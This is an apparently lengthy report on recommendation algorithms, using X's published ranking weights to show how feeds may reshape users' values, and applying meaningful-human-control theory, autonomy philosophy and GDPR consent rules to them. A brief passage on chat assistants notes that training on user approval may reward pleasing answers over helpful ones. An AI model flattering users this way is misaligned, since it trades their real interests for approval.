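# Meaningful human control over recommendation algorithms that shape what people value

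## How feeds are ranked and how ranking can change what people value

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or songs, for each user. Social media platforms use recommender systems to build their main feeds, and streaming services, online shops and news sites use them too. The technique goes back to the collaborative filtering of the 1990s, which found items that the same people tended to like. Unlike a search engine, a recommender needs no request, so it can show people news events they haven't heard of and couldn't search for. It also means that software chooses much of what people see.

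People form their views of what matters partly from what they see others do, praise and argue about. Software that chooses what they see may therefore change what they care about as well as what they watch. Whether they can keep control over that influence depends first on how the software chooses.

### The three stages of a feed

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes a design that most large recommenders share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough filter then cuts a pool of up to billions of items to the few hundred or few thousand that might suit the user. The system scores each of these candidates, then adjusts the order by comparing the best items with one another, so that one topic or source does not fill the screen.

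The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published enough of its code to show these stages in a working product. According to the description released with the code (X, 2026), candidates for the "For You" feed are either recent posts from accounts the user follows or posts from elsewhere on the network. To find the second kind, the software converts the user's characteristics and past behaviour into a list of numbers, converts every post into a similar list, and retrieves the posts whose numbers match best. This is profiling, the automated use of personal data to infer a person's interests or traits. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked accounts or with muted keywords.

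### The score

For each remaining post, a model predicts how likely the user is to take each of a number of actions. X's description lists fifteen, from liking and replying to muting the author and reporting the post; *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the larger code release of August 2026, counts about sixty predictions. The score is their weighted sum:

Score(u, i) = w₁ · P(a₁ | u, i) + w₂ · P(a₂ | u, i) + … + wₙ · P(aₙ | u, i)

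Here u is the user, including the user's past actions, and i is the item. Each a is an action, such as a reply. P(a | u, i) is the model's estimate of the probability that this user will take that action on this item. Each w is a weight, a number for how much the company wants that action or wants to avoid it. The model learns the probabilities from data, and the company sets the weights. Many platforms add other signals to the sum, such as the credibility of a source.

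Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch report that the August release included these weights. Hutchinson (2026) listed the main positive ones in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*. The table also includes the weights for viewing time and for reporting a post, both from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. The August weight for "not interested" comes from Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's running log of changes to the code.

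| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sharing by direct message | about 5 |
| Following the author | about 4 |
| Reposting | about 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Hutchinson wrote that a copied link is worth 40 times as much as a like. This is easy to misread, because the weights multiply the predicted probability of each action, not counts of past actions. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large for their small probability to make any difference.

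Suppose Ruth, who has just taken up running, opens the app and two posts compete for the top place (the probabilities here are invented). For the first, a fitness video, the model estimates a 10% chance that she will like it, 1% that she will reply, 0.5% that she will copy the link and 0.01% that she will report it. The video's score is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.0234, or about 0.177. The second is a painting posted by a museum she follows, with a 30% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply. Its score is 0.15 + 0.01, or 0.16. The video ranks first, although Ruth is three times as likely to like the painting.

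The third stage can reverse that result, using constants that Ruth did not choose. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. If Ruth does not follow the account that posted the video, its score falls to about 0.13 and the painting ranks first. Other adjustments reduce repetition. An author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and later posts keep less, but never below 25%. A last pass penalises posts that closely resemble each other.

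The weights also change over time. Mick found that by December 2026 the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight on "not interested" had moved to −55.72. The kinds of behaviour in the formula have changed too. In 2023, when Twitter became the first major platform to publish its formula, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan examined it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* He welcomed the fact that the formula did not appear to predict how long a user would pause over a post, since a system that rewards pausing will promote material people cannot help staring at. The 2026 formula rewards viewing time, though only slightly.

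### Engagement, preferences and values

Every positively weighted item in that table is a form of engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, likes, shares, comments and watch time. Platforms use engagement because it is plentiful and often goes along with something of value to the user or the company. Stray and colleagues' definition covers behaviours "thought to correlate with value", but they also list reasons why the correlation fails, such as cognitive biases, missing information and lowered expectations.

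Ruth's case shows that engagement can miss a person's values. After a month her feed is full of fitness videos, and she usually picks one over a news report. That is a preference, a ranking of options that a person may show in behaviour or state when asked. She also believes that health matters and that friendship matters more. Those beliefs are values, or lasting views of what is good, and she can use them to judge her own preferences. She may watch the videos every evening and think that she watches too many. The videos also supply evaluative inputs, meaning anything a person draws on in judging what matters. These include a trainer's argument for discipline, a stranger's before-and-after photographs, the admiring comments underneath, and the comparison Ruth makes with herself.

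A system that ranks by engagement observes what people respond to and has only indirect evidence of what they value. Several studies suggest that the difference is large enough to matter. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the feeds of X users with the values those users professed. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), 715 users completed a survey on 19 basic values identified by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, ranging from humility to hedonism. The researchers then scored the posts in each person's "Following" and "For You" feeds on the same scale. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts into "For You" if they were at odds with a user's values than if they were in line with them. They suggest this happens because people respond to what provokes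 them and the platform treats the response as a wish for more.

Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) readily distinguished content that draws engagement from content an ideal feed should put first. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that feeds ranked by people's chosen values differed substantially from engagement-based feeds. Stated values are imperfect evidence too, since people tend to give survey answers that others would approve of. A feed can also conflict with a person's values without changing them, and changing them would require some further process.

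### How ranking could alter values

Ranking could plausibly change what people value through several processes, but only experiments that change people's feeds can show how strong each one is.

Repeated exposure is the simplest way ranking can change what people value. X filters out posts the user has already seen, so a theme returns in new posts by new people. If Ruth keeps meeting adults who train before dawn, she may come to see this as an ordinary part of a good life, though no one has argued for it. The penalties on repeated authors and similar posts limit the effect within a single feed, but they do less about a theme that comes back every day for months.

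Ruth also compares herself with the people she sees. Stray and colleagues note that researchers have proposed upward comparison, measuring oneself against people who seem to be doing better, as one link between social media and depression or anxiety. This comparison would change Ruth's values only if she adopted the strangers' standard as her own, so that a slow run with a friend began to count as a failure.

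Visible approval could push her the same way. Likes and praise are reasonable evidence of what other people admire, and everyone relies on such evidence to some extent. But a ranked feed shows her a poor sample. The system chose the posts for the responses it expected from her, so she sees little of the approval people give to things that make dull posts, such as patience with a sick parent.

The weights also affect what creators post. Hutchinson's article presented X's weights as posting advice, and creators who follow it will make more of whatever people forward and reply to. Mick reports that in November 2026 X added labels for posts that push readers to reply, share or click. According to X's description of the reply label, predicted replies no longer count towards such a post's rank, though Mick could not confirm that this change was active. A remedy that changes only the order of the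 feed doesn't remove the weights' effect on creators, because a person who reads posts strictly by date still reads what creators made for the ranking.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes another way people's values can change, through metrics such as likes and retweets. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) defines its title term as what happens when a person with rich and subtle values enters a social setting that presents simplified, usually quantified versions of them, and those versions come to dominate the person's practical reasoning. The paper begins with two friends, John and Shelley, on a long European holiday. They would not go to the opera because it offered too few steps for their fitness trackers, and they cancelled dinners when they had not met the day's goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more. In an interview on the radio programme Science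 Friday, Nguyen described people who stop caring about connecting with others on social media and start caring about likes and follows.

Nguyen argues that numbers have this power because they are crisp, so people find them persuasive both in arguments with others and in their own deliberation. Ruth took up running for her health, for company and for time outdoors, which are hard to weigh against each other, but the likes on her posted runs are easy to add up. If she let the likes guide her, Nguyen objects, she would have outsourced a central part of governing herself, the continuing work of fitting her values to her own experience. "We buy our values off the rack," he writes. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes a later formulation that extends the idea to values that are still developing, which makes it particularly relevant to adolescents.

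Even without a recommender, a like count in a date-ordered feed could cause value capture. Ranking makes value capture a greater concern because posts that the model predicts will draw responses reach more people, and the person who posts them sees the result as a number.

### The feedback loop

Each of these routes can reinforce itself. When Ruth pauses over a marathon video, the model uses that pause the next time it predicts her behaviour, and her next feed contains more running. Her response to that feed is also recorded, and later versions of the model can learn from it and from the records of people who resemble her. X has removed its hand-written rules for relevance, so its model infers what is relevant to her from records of engagement. Tapping "not interested" is one of the few ways Ruth can influence this loop through her judgement rather than her attention.

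The record does not show whether Ruth always had a taste for endurance sport and the system found it, or whether the system produced the taste by showing her little else. In both cases, her engagement rises and the system's predictions improve. A recommender can become more accurate by learning about a person or by making the person easier to predict, and its accuracy alone does not reveal which has happened.

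The feedback loop between users and ranking algorithms may not always narrow what people see. Simulations that Stray and colleagues review suggest that optimising for engagement could drive users into ever narrower selections. But in observations of real news feeds, personalised news seems no less diverse than what human editors choose, and social media users read a wider range of news sources than non-users, though also more partisan ones. Those observations concern the variety of news rather than values, and they predate the current generation of ranking models. The loop also makes it hard to infer a ranking change's effects from the code. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the gain in reach might have been smaller or larger than that, because it depended on how users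 and the algorithm responded to each other.

### Influence people would welcome

In *Beyond Algorethics*, Machidon (2025) makes the general objection that recommenders reduce a person to a profile of past behaviour and reshape preferences as well as reflecting them. The second point is probably right, but reshaping preferences is not bad in itself, since teachers, friends and novels do it too. If a stray video leads Ruth to join a rowing club and she is glad she did, the feed has helped her by changing her preferences.

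No way of ordering a feed is neutral. Sorting by date gives the most room to whoever posts most often, as DiResta and Kramer (2026) observe in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, which presents MySky, a feed whose pipeline users can see. Since any order will influence people somehow, it is more useful to ask which influences they would accept than to look for a neutral one.

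One test is reflective endorsement, which means that Ruth approves of her new preference after considering it and how she came to have it. Her interest in rowing passes this test. Suppose instead that she now judges her worth by her waist measurement, and would be dismayed to learn how many of the bodies in her feed were there because people lingered over them. That influence fails, even if she engages with the videos every day. Neither the amount of change nor the amount of engagement distinguishes the two cases.

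The test is harder to apply when the influence has changed the standard Ruth judges by. If the numbers have captured her values, she may look back on the change and approve of it. Giving some people what they currently want would also harm them. Stray and colleagues ask whether a system that can infer that someone has an eating disorder may, or even must, refuse to show them the dieting videos they ask for. Refusing overrides the person's stated wish, but complying may worsen the illness.

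### Chat assistants

Chat assistants raise some of the same questions as feeds. They also give people material for forming value judgments, and developers can train them on users' approval, which may reward pleasing answers over helpful ones. Feeds and chat assistants can also share technology. For example, X adapted its ranking model from Grok-1, a language model built by the AI company xAI.

These differences affect how assistants and feeds can change what people value. A person usually begins by asking an assistant something, so the answer can be judged against that request. The assistant writes its reply instead of choosing among other people's posts, and an ordinary private chat has no like counts or creators competing for reach, so visible approval and rewards to creators matter less. Argument matters more, because an assistant can address Ruth's particular doubts about whether to train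 through an injury for as long as she keeps writing.

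## What would make human control over a recommender meaningful

Ruth can already control her feed to some extent by blocking accounts, muting words and tapping "not interested". Stray and colleagues think users should also be able to select what they see and how far the system personalises it, and should understand the processes that determine the result. They add that feeling in control is different from having control. A button that does nothing could make Ruth feel in control, so a designer or auditor needs an account of what real control consists of, and the most developed one comes from a debate about weapons.

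### From weapons to other automated systems

*Killer Robots* (2013), by the British weapons-law campaign group Article 36, called on the British government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Ministers had already promised that weapons would always stay under human control, but the group thought this promised too little, since someone sets the parameters of a mission even for a fully autonomous weapon. It listed three requirements. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system suggested a target, and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. A later briefing, Article 36 (2015), said that control must at minimum be more than a person pressing a button when a computer tells them to.

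The phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" soon lost its last three words. UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, pointed out that this left it unclear whether people meant control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over each attack. Control over a feed is similarly unclear, since it could mean control over each item, one person's feed, or the rules that rank everyone's. The system scores too many items on every visit for anyone to approve each one. Article 36 held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out many attacks that each need timely consideration. People therefore have to control a recommender mostly through rules that they set in advance and can revise.

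Wood (2026) defends control of this kind even for weapons that no one can guide or recall after launch. He argues that choosing the place, the time and the permitted targets can give people enough control, because it limits what the weapon can do. He borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the machine executes them. X's weights and filters belong to the policy loop. But Wood excludes systems that learn while in use, and a recommender takes in every response it gets from users. The same weights can produce a different feed three months later, so whoever sets them has to keep checking their effects.

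### Guidance control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observed that policymakers and designers still lacked a detailed theory of meaningful human control. They based theirs on *Responsibility and Control* (1998), in which the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people can be responsible for their actions even if earlier causes explain everything they do, but that this responsibility requires guidance control.

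Guidance control requires the process leading to an action to respond to reasons. In a broad enough range of circumstances, that process must lead the person to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it. Someone with agoraphobia may see that a stranger in the street needs help, accept that this is a reason to go out, and still be unable to leave the house.

The process must also be the person's own. People make it their own by taking responsibility for it, which means seeing that their choices affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for the effects. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision. Brainwashing, subliminal persuasion and strong nudging violate this ownership condition because, although the resulting behaviour may respond to reasons, those reasons are somebody else's.

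A recommender could interfere with ownership in this way, by acting on the processes through which Ruth controls herself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention such manipulation mainly as an analogy. Their theory is about control over the machine, so it has to be extended to cover a machine that changes its user.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine and the people and institutions around it as part of the process through which humans act. They adapt both halves of guidance control to this process. One half, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons. It must do so "demonstrably and verifiably", which matters to an auditor.

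The definition of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and depends on what would happen if things were different. A thermometer tracks the temperature because a colder room would produce a lower reading. An image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies did not track the difference between them, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them and it had learned to detect snow. It gave good results, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

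Ruth's feed may be tracking her engagement rather than her aims. Suppose she decides to give her evenings to friends instead of running but still pauses whenever a marathon video appears. If her feed stays the same, it was tracking her pauses, which happened to match her aims while she was keen on running. An auditor could test for this by changing a user's stated aim while keeping their clicks and pauses constant, then changing the clicks and pauses while keeping the aim constant. A feed that changes only in the second test does not track the aim, even if its users are satisfied.

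Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires that outcomes lead back to at least one person who helps design or use the system and who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. The condition fails in a case they describe, where programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Everyone acts in good faith, but nobody is in a position to prevent the harm.

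A system can meet both conditions without being good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control, and is plainly culpable. Similarly, a company could have excellent control over a recommender that it had built to be hard to stop using, and this would not give Ruth any control over it.

### Is the concept too vague to use?

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that the concept has remained vague and contested in law, citing Robbins and Davidovic among others. These critics complain that the phrase does not settle which humans should have control, what they should control, or what the control is for. The last omission is the most serious in practice because each purpose calls for something different. Control for safety calls for someone who can stop the system in time, control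 for accountability calls for records and a responsible person, and control for consent calls for explanations that the affected people can use to object.

Some defenders agree that the term is vague but deny that this is a fault. For Roff and Moyes (2016), the word "meaningful" mainly indicates that the concept still needs to be defined collectively, and it leaves room for negotiation. Kozlovski says that the framework is deliberately vague about how well a person must understand a system, so that designers can adapt it to different contexts. This vagueness is reasonable at the start of a treaty negotiation, but it gives an auditor nothing to check and would let a platform call almost any settings page meaningful control.

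Others have tried to make the idea more exact. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reviews how it spread from defence to automated driving and healthcare, and proposes general principles for applying it. Calvert reports that driving researchers have even developed a numerical score for how much control each person involved can exert. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four properties that designers can work towards, and illustrate them with automated vehicles and hiring software. The table extends these four properties to a feed.

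| Property | What it could require of a feed |
|---|---|
| The system has an explicit domain of morally loaded situations in which it should operate | The company states which situations its ranking may handle and which it may not, such as choosing dieting videos for someone who shows signs of an eating disorder |
| Humans and software have appropriate and compatible representations | Ruth can see and correct what the system infers about her, and has a roughly true picture of what it rewards |
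| A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system | Ruth answers only for choices that her controls really give her |
| Explicit links connect the software's actions to humans aware of their responsibility | Each change to the weights leads back to someone who approved it and knew what was at stake |

These properties address much of the complaint, but they don't specify a purpose. For recommenders that shape what people value, the purpose must include people's ability to form and revise their own values, and someone's duty to answer for the influence. Once that purpose is fixed, we can ask whose reasons count.

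### Whose reasons should a feed track?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition of tracking requires a system to respond to human reasons but doesn't specify whose. A feed could track Ruth's impulse to watch the next video, her considered aims, other users' interests, the provider's interest in revenue, or the public's interest in, say, a well-informed electorate.

Calvert describes a scale, devised by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, that orders reasons by how closely they bear on what the system does. A driver's intention to steer right is close to the car's movement, the plan to get home safely is more distant, and society's traffic norms are more distant still. For Ruth, wanting to see how a video ends is close, her plan to be asleep by eleven is further away, and her belief that friendship matters more than fitness is further still. A ranking formula built on predicted clicks and seconds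 of viewing mostly reflects the close reasons.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest a simple rule for a vehicle: follow the most immediate reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. For a feed, this would mean showing Ruth the video unless it is past eleven. The rule works well when all the reasons are hers. But a reason's distance does not determine its authority, so the rule works badly when the reasons belong to different people. It would let the norms of a society or government, which are the most distant reasons, override hers every time.

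The word "reasons" is also ambiguous, as Kozlovski notes with reference to Veluwenkamp. A motivating reason is whatever moves a person to act, and a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Veluwenkamp thinks a system should track the normative kind. Someone with an addiction has a strong motive to take the drug but cannot respond to the reasons for stopping. His view suits feeds, because a feed that served every motive would serve compulsions too. But it also gives the provider an opening to decide what is good for Ruth. It is safer to treat her considered aims as the best available evidence of her normative reasons, and to let the provider override them only in narrow cases it has declared in advance.

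Wood objects that tracking is too strict a requirement. His office thermostat keeps the temperature he sets, but it can't detect his moral reason to turn up the heat when a colleague with a medical condition visits. If he forgets to adjust it, the failure is his, and the thermostat was still under his control. That seems right for thermostats, because the person who chooses the setting usually sits in the room. With a feed, the company chooses the weights and Ruth lives with the results. The feed carries out the company's will very well, but tracking is needed to assess whether it responds to hers.

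A user's considered aims should carry the most weight in her own feed, and the system should treat her clicks as fallible evidence of those aims. But other people have interests too, so a settled wish to see a neighbour humiliated gives the system no reason to supply the material. The provider's need for revenue is also legitimate, since a feed has to be of some use to its operator. It becomes a problem when it displaces the user's aims and no one tells her.

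Even all the right reasons, weighed against each other, may not favour one feed. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination. Ruth values health and friendship, and there may be no fact about whether ten running posts and five from friends serve her better than five running posts and ten from friends. The system still has to put something first. If the company settles every such case by revenue, it can steer her steadily in one direction without ever acting against a reason she holds. An actual choice by Ruth, or a public procedure for setting defaults, would add the most in these cases.

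### Who could answer for a feed?

Tracing looks hard to satisfy when thousands of engineers tune a system. One team improves the prediction of replies, another changes the penalty for repeated authors, and a third runs the experiments that decide which version to launch. An engineer may understand one model closely and never think about how the whole feed affects a new runner, while an executive may accept responsibility for the product with only a vague idea of what the weights promote. This is the same gap that separates programmers from commanders, but it involves many more people.

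Kozlovski warns against a company trying to close the gap merely by appointing someone, using the case of a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Naming the safety driver or a software engineer responsible would not have achieved tracing unless that person was trained for the role and the system made it feasible to carry it out. The principle that responsibility should match ability and authority also rules out shifting responsibility to users. Ruth is not responsible for her feed merely because she accepted the terms and had a mute button.

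Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires the responsible person to understand the system's capabilities and its possible effects in the world. That person doesn't have to explain in full why a large model gave one video a slightly higher score than another, which probably nobody can do. A senior manager could have the required understanding of a recommender, but only if the company measures its effects. If nobody has looked at whether the feed changes what people care about, nobody can satisfy the condition for that influence, even if the company has formally put someone in charge.

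Kozlovski separates three senses of responsibility, which help specify what the manager would owe. A person is accountable for an act if it is fitting to blame or sanction them for it, and answerable if they can explain and justify what happened. The act is attributable to them if it reflects their own values. Answerability is the most useful of these for a feed, because Ruth or a regulator can ask for an explanation before anyone has proved harm or fault. The manager could answer using a record of who approved each objective and launch, what they expected and what they found afterwards. Whether failing to answer should carry legal penalties is a separate question.

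### When a feed has helped to create the reasons it tracks

Suppose a platform meets both conditions. Its feed responds to Ruth's considered aims, and a well-informed manager answers for it. Over a year, the feed also changes those aims. It still passes the counterfactual test throughout, because at every moment it gives her what she would approve of on reflection, and it would be different if her aims were different. But nobody can tell from the test what her aims would have been without the feed.

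Tracking cannot detect this because it takes the reasons as given. Detecting it requires an account of when an aim is a person's own, and philosophers of autonomy have offered three kinds.

Reflective endorsement is the most direct. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that craving. Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), described autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's preferences and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values. This explains what is wrong when Ruth watches videos every night and wishes she didn't. A platform can also apply the idea fairly easily by asking people what they endorse. But the feed may have changed the standard Ruth judges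 by, and a second level of desire doesn't solve that problem. A third level wouldn't either, because the feed could have shaped it too.

Historical accounts therefore look at how the preference arose. In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), John Christman asked whether the person would have resisted the process that produced a desire if they had paid attention to it with their ability to reflect unimpaired. Alfred Mele argued for this kind of account with a story in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works tirelessly because she has come to value hard work. Her colleague Beth is just as able but more relaxed, until their dean has brainwashers give her Ann's values overnight. Beth now endorses her new life as fully as Ann endorses hers. Most readers conclude that only Ann's values are her own. Since the two women's present attitudes don't differ, the difference must lie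 in their pasts.

Unlike someone who is brainwashed, Ruth saw each post and could have thought about it, but she could not see how the feed selected the posts. This suggests a practical version of Christman's test, in which we show her how the selection worked and ask whether she would have gone along with it. People pick up many of their values in childhood without examining them, so almost nothing anyone cares about would pass a strict version of this test. The feed has also already influenced Ruth by the time she answers. Her answer is better evidence than approval given without knowing how the selection worked, but it cannot replace a comparison with people who saw a different feed.

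Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) argues that autonomy also requires an adequate range of options, a condition that does not depend on what is in Ruth's mind. Raz imagines a man trapped in a pit with enough food to survive, whose only choices are things like whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his ear. The man makes plenty of choices, but none of them matters much. A feed with a thousand fitness videos likewise has many items but a small range, although Ruth can put down her phone. An auditor could check the range without asking her anything, which makes the condition attractive where endorsement is suspect. But somebody has to judge which options differ in substance, and variety that appears only on the fortieth screen is of little use. People also adapt their wishes to whatever is on offer.

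A standard for recommenders needs something from all three accounts, because each is strong where another is weak. Relying on Ruth's endorsement respects her judgement, but it can be circular, since the recommender may have shaped that judgement. The history of how her views formed would reveal this, but it is hard to reconstruct. An adequate range of options protects her ability to change her mind even if nobody can establish how her present views arose.

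### Measuring autonomy with a questionnaire

In *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, Varshney (2020) suggested a more direct approach, which is to borrow a measure of autonomy from self-determination theory. Engineers can design for fairness and privacy because both have standard measures, but autonomy has none. This psychological theory holds that people thrive when they satisfy their needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness to others, and it treats autonomy as the most important.

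The Index of Autonomous Functioning was designed to measure a trait of individuals. Its three parts cover how closely people's actions match who they think they are, how interested they are in their own experience, and how resistant they are to control by others. Varshney would average the scores of a recommender's users and treat the result as a measure of the system, as researchers have already done with technologies for older people. Designers could then train systems on this feedback.

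The proposal would give companies a number to watch other than engagement, but they would need to interpret it carefully. A trait is by definition fairly stable, so a few weeks of a changed feed might not affect the score. Simply comparing platforms would confuse the effect of a feed with differences between the people who choose it, and only random assignment could separate the two. More seriously, a questionnaire records only the pressure that people notice. If Ruth has adopted the feed's standard as her own, her actions will agree with her values again and her score may rise. A falling score would therefore be a good reason to investigate, but a high score should not reassure anyone. Training a system to raise the score would make it even less informative.

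### Five questions for a recommender

None of these works includes a test that an auditor could apply directly to a feed. The five questions below are this report's own, and they combine tracking and tracing with what the theories of autonomy add about history and options. A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another.

1. **Does the system respond to considered instructions?** If Ruth says that she wants fewer fitness videos, her feed should contain fewer, even if she still pauses over the ones that remain. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Steer the Black-Box?*, built a test of something close to this. They define controllability as a system's ability to respond to explicit guidance, and use cooperating software agents to see whether a recommender can be steered towards particular content, towards a different interest profile and away from its bias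 towards popular items. Their definition covers the response. Whether an instruction reflects a considered aim or a passing mood is a further matter, which depends on when and how the platform asks.

2. **Does the response last?** A feed that obeys for two days and then relearns the old pattern from Ruth's pauses has not tracked her aim. The instruction should hold until she changes it, including after the company updates its model.

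3. **Can the person understand it?** Ruth doesn't need to read the code. She needs to be able to predict roughly what a control will do and to find out why a theme keeps coming back. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers must not make it unduly difficult for users to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do. The same information lets her judge how she came by a preference.

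4. **Can its effects be undone?** Deleting a profile is simple, and the feed can start again the same day. Ruth's changed view of her own body will not reset with it. The realistic demand is that she can leave, see a substantially different selection, and reconsider without losing her contacts or her past posts. The harder an effect is to reverse, the stronger the case for preventing it.

5. **Who answers for it?** There should be an identifiable person who knows what the feed does to people, has the authority to change it, and accepts that others may hold them responsible. If the company can name only a team, a vendor or the user, the answer is nobody.

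## What individual consent can and cannot protect

Companies usually justify their use of personal data by saying that people agreed to it. Agreement changes what others may do to a person. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) quotes the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd's remark that consent turns "a trespass into a dinner party". If Ruth's agreement to her feed had the same force, there would be much less to worry about, because she would have chosen its influence on her. Whether it does depends on how many of the conditions for valid consent a feed can meet.

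### The conditions of valid consent

The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) sets the most detailed legal standard for consent. Consent must be informed, freely given, specific and unambiguous. The company must be able to prove that it obtained consent, and the person must be able to withdraw it at any time. These rules govern the use of personal data, and consent is only one of several legal grounds for using that data. Ruth could validly agree to let a company use her clicks to select posts without agreeing to any effect on what she cares about. The conditions still show what the company would have to establish if it claimed that she had also accepted that effect.

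**Information.** Solove writes that European regulators expect people to learn at least who will use their data, for what purpose, what kinds of data will be used, whether software will make decisions with it, and that they can withdraw consent. He objects that people could know all of this and still not know how likely the processing is to harm them. Information about a feed also goes out of date, as when X changed the weights in its formula within months of publishing them. And a company that has never measured whether its feed changes people's values can't tell Ruth whether it does, even in a clearly written notice.

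Ruth's consent is voluntary only if she can refuse without suffering for it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, examined this condition for large platforms that make users either pay or accept targeted advertising. It observed that people who refuse both may lose touch with friends, or lose access to news they cannot easily find elsewhere, details of their children's activities, or a professional network (EDPB, 2024). These losses are more likely on large platforms because more people use them. The opinion concerned advertising, but Ruth would face the same losses if she had to accept a personalised feed or leave. She would lose much less if the platform also offered a feed ordered without profiling, for example by date, as the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to do.

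Consent must be specific to each purpose. A television company that has permission to suggest films from a customer's viewing habits must ask again before it lets advertisers use those habits. This rule is harder to apply to ranking, because the stated purpose, "personalising your feed", can stay the same while the company changes what the feed rewards. Someone who agreed to a personalised feed may not want one that rewards viewing time if she tends to stare at things she would rather not see. Asking users again after every change would be absurd, so somebody has to decide which changes are large enough to require new consent.

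**Withdrawal.** Ruth must be able to withdraw her consent as easily as she gave it. This condition suits a feed best, because she can switch off profiling at any time, whatever she misunderstood when she joined. The company must then stop using her data and usually has to delete it, but Ruth keeps whatever standards she has already picked up from the feed.

### Too much to know and too many requests

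In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, Solove (2013) argued that privacy law relies too heavily on individuals to manage their own data. People decide about one use at a time, while the harms build up across many uses and are better judged together. Feeds raise much the same problem. No single marathon video harms Ruth, and she would be right to accept each one if asked. A month of them may harm her, but nobody asks her to consent to the month as a whole.

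Reading privacy policies more carefully would not help a user much. In *Murky Consent*, Solove cites 2008 research that estimated that the average policy was 2,514 words long and that reading every policy a person encounters would take about 201 hours a year. Policies have grown since. Simplifying them doesn't seem to help either. In an experiment by the legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar and colleagues, simplified notices had essentially no effect on people's understanding of them. Solove, who has studied privacy for more than 25 years, says he still cannot confidently decide whether to share information about his life on Facebook.

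Finer choices create a different problem. Solove cites a study in which people who faced more privacy options felt worse about choosing and regretted their choices more. Requests also become so frequent that people click whatever makes them go away, as they do with cookie banners. EU governments have begun to respond. The negotiating position they agreed in October would make websites wait four months before asking again after a refusal, and would exempt some advertising cookies from consent (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The European Parliament had not yet taken a position. The four-month wait would reduce repeat requests, but people's answers would be no better informed.

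Solove thinks that letting the state decide which uses of data are acceptable would take too much choice away from people, some of whom knowingly trade their data for discounts or free services. He calls this the consent dilemma, because consent often fails to protect people but removing it denies them a choice. He proposes keeping consent but letting it authorise much less. "Murky consent" would give a company only a weak, revocable licence. The company would have to ask in a way that suits the risk, respect people's reasonable expectations, put their interests before its own, and avoid unreasonable risks to them or to society.

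The duty of loyalty is fairly clear when the interest at stake is keeping data secure, but much less clear when it is how much running should matter to Ruth compared with friendship. A company that ranked her interests for her would be making a judgement she ought to make herself. The duty about expectations avoids this problem. A person who follows runners expects posts about running, but she doesn't expect the system to choose bodies for her to look at because she lingered over similar ones, and a line in the terms of service shouldn't be enough to permit it.

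### Choosing in advance and choosing in the moment

Suppose Ruth understands how her feed works. On Sunday she decides to watch only twenty minutes a day, and on Monday night she watches for two hours. Both are choices, but a platform that treats continued use as continued agreement counts only the one she made on Monday.

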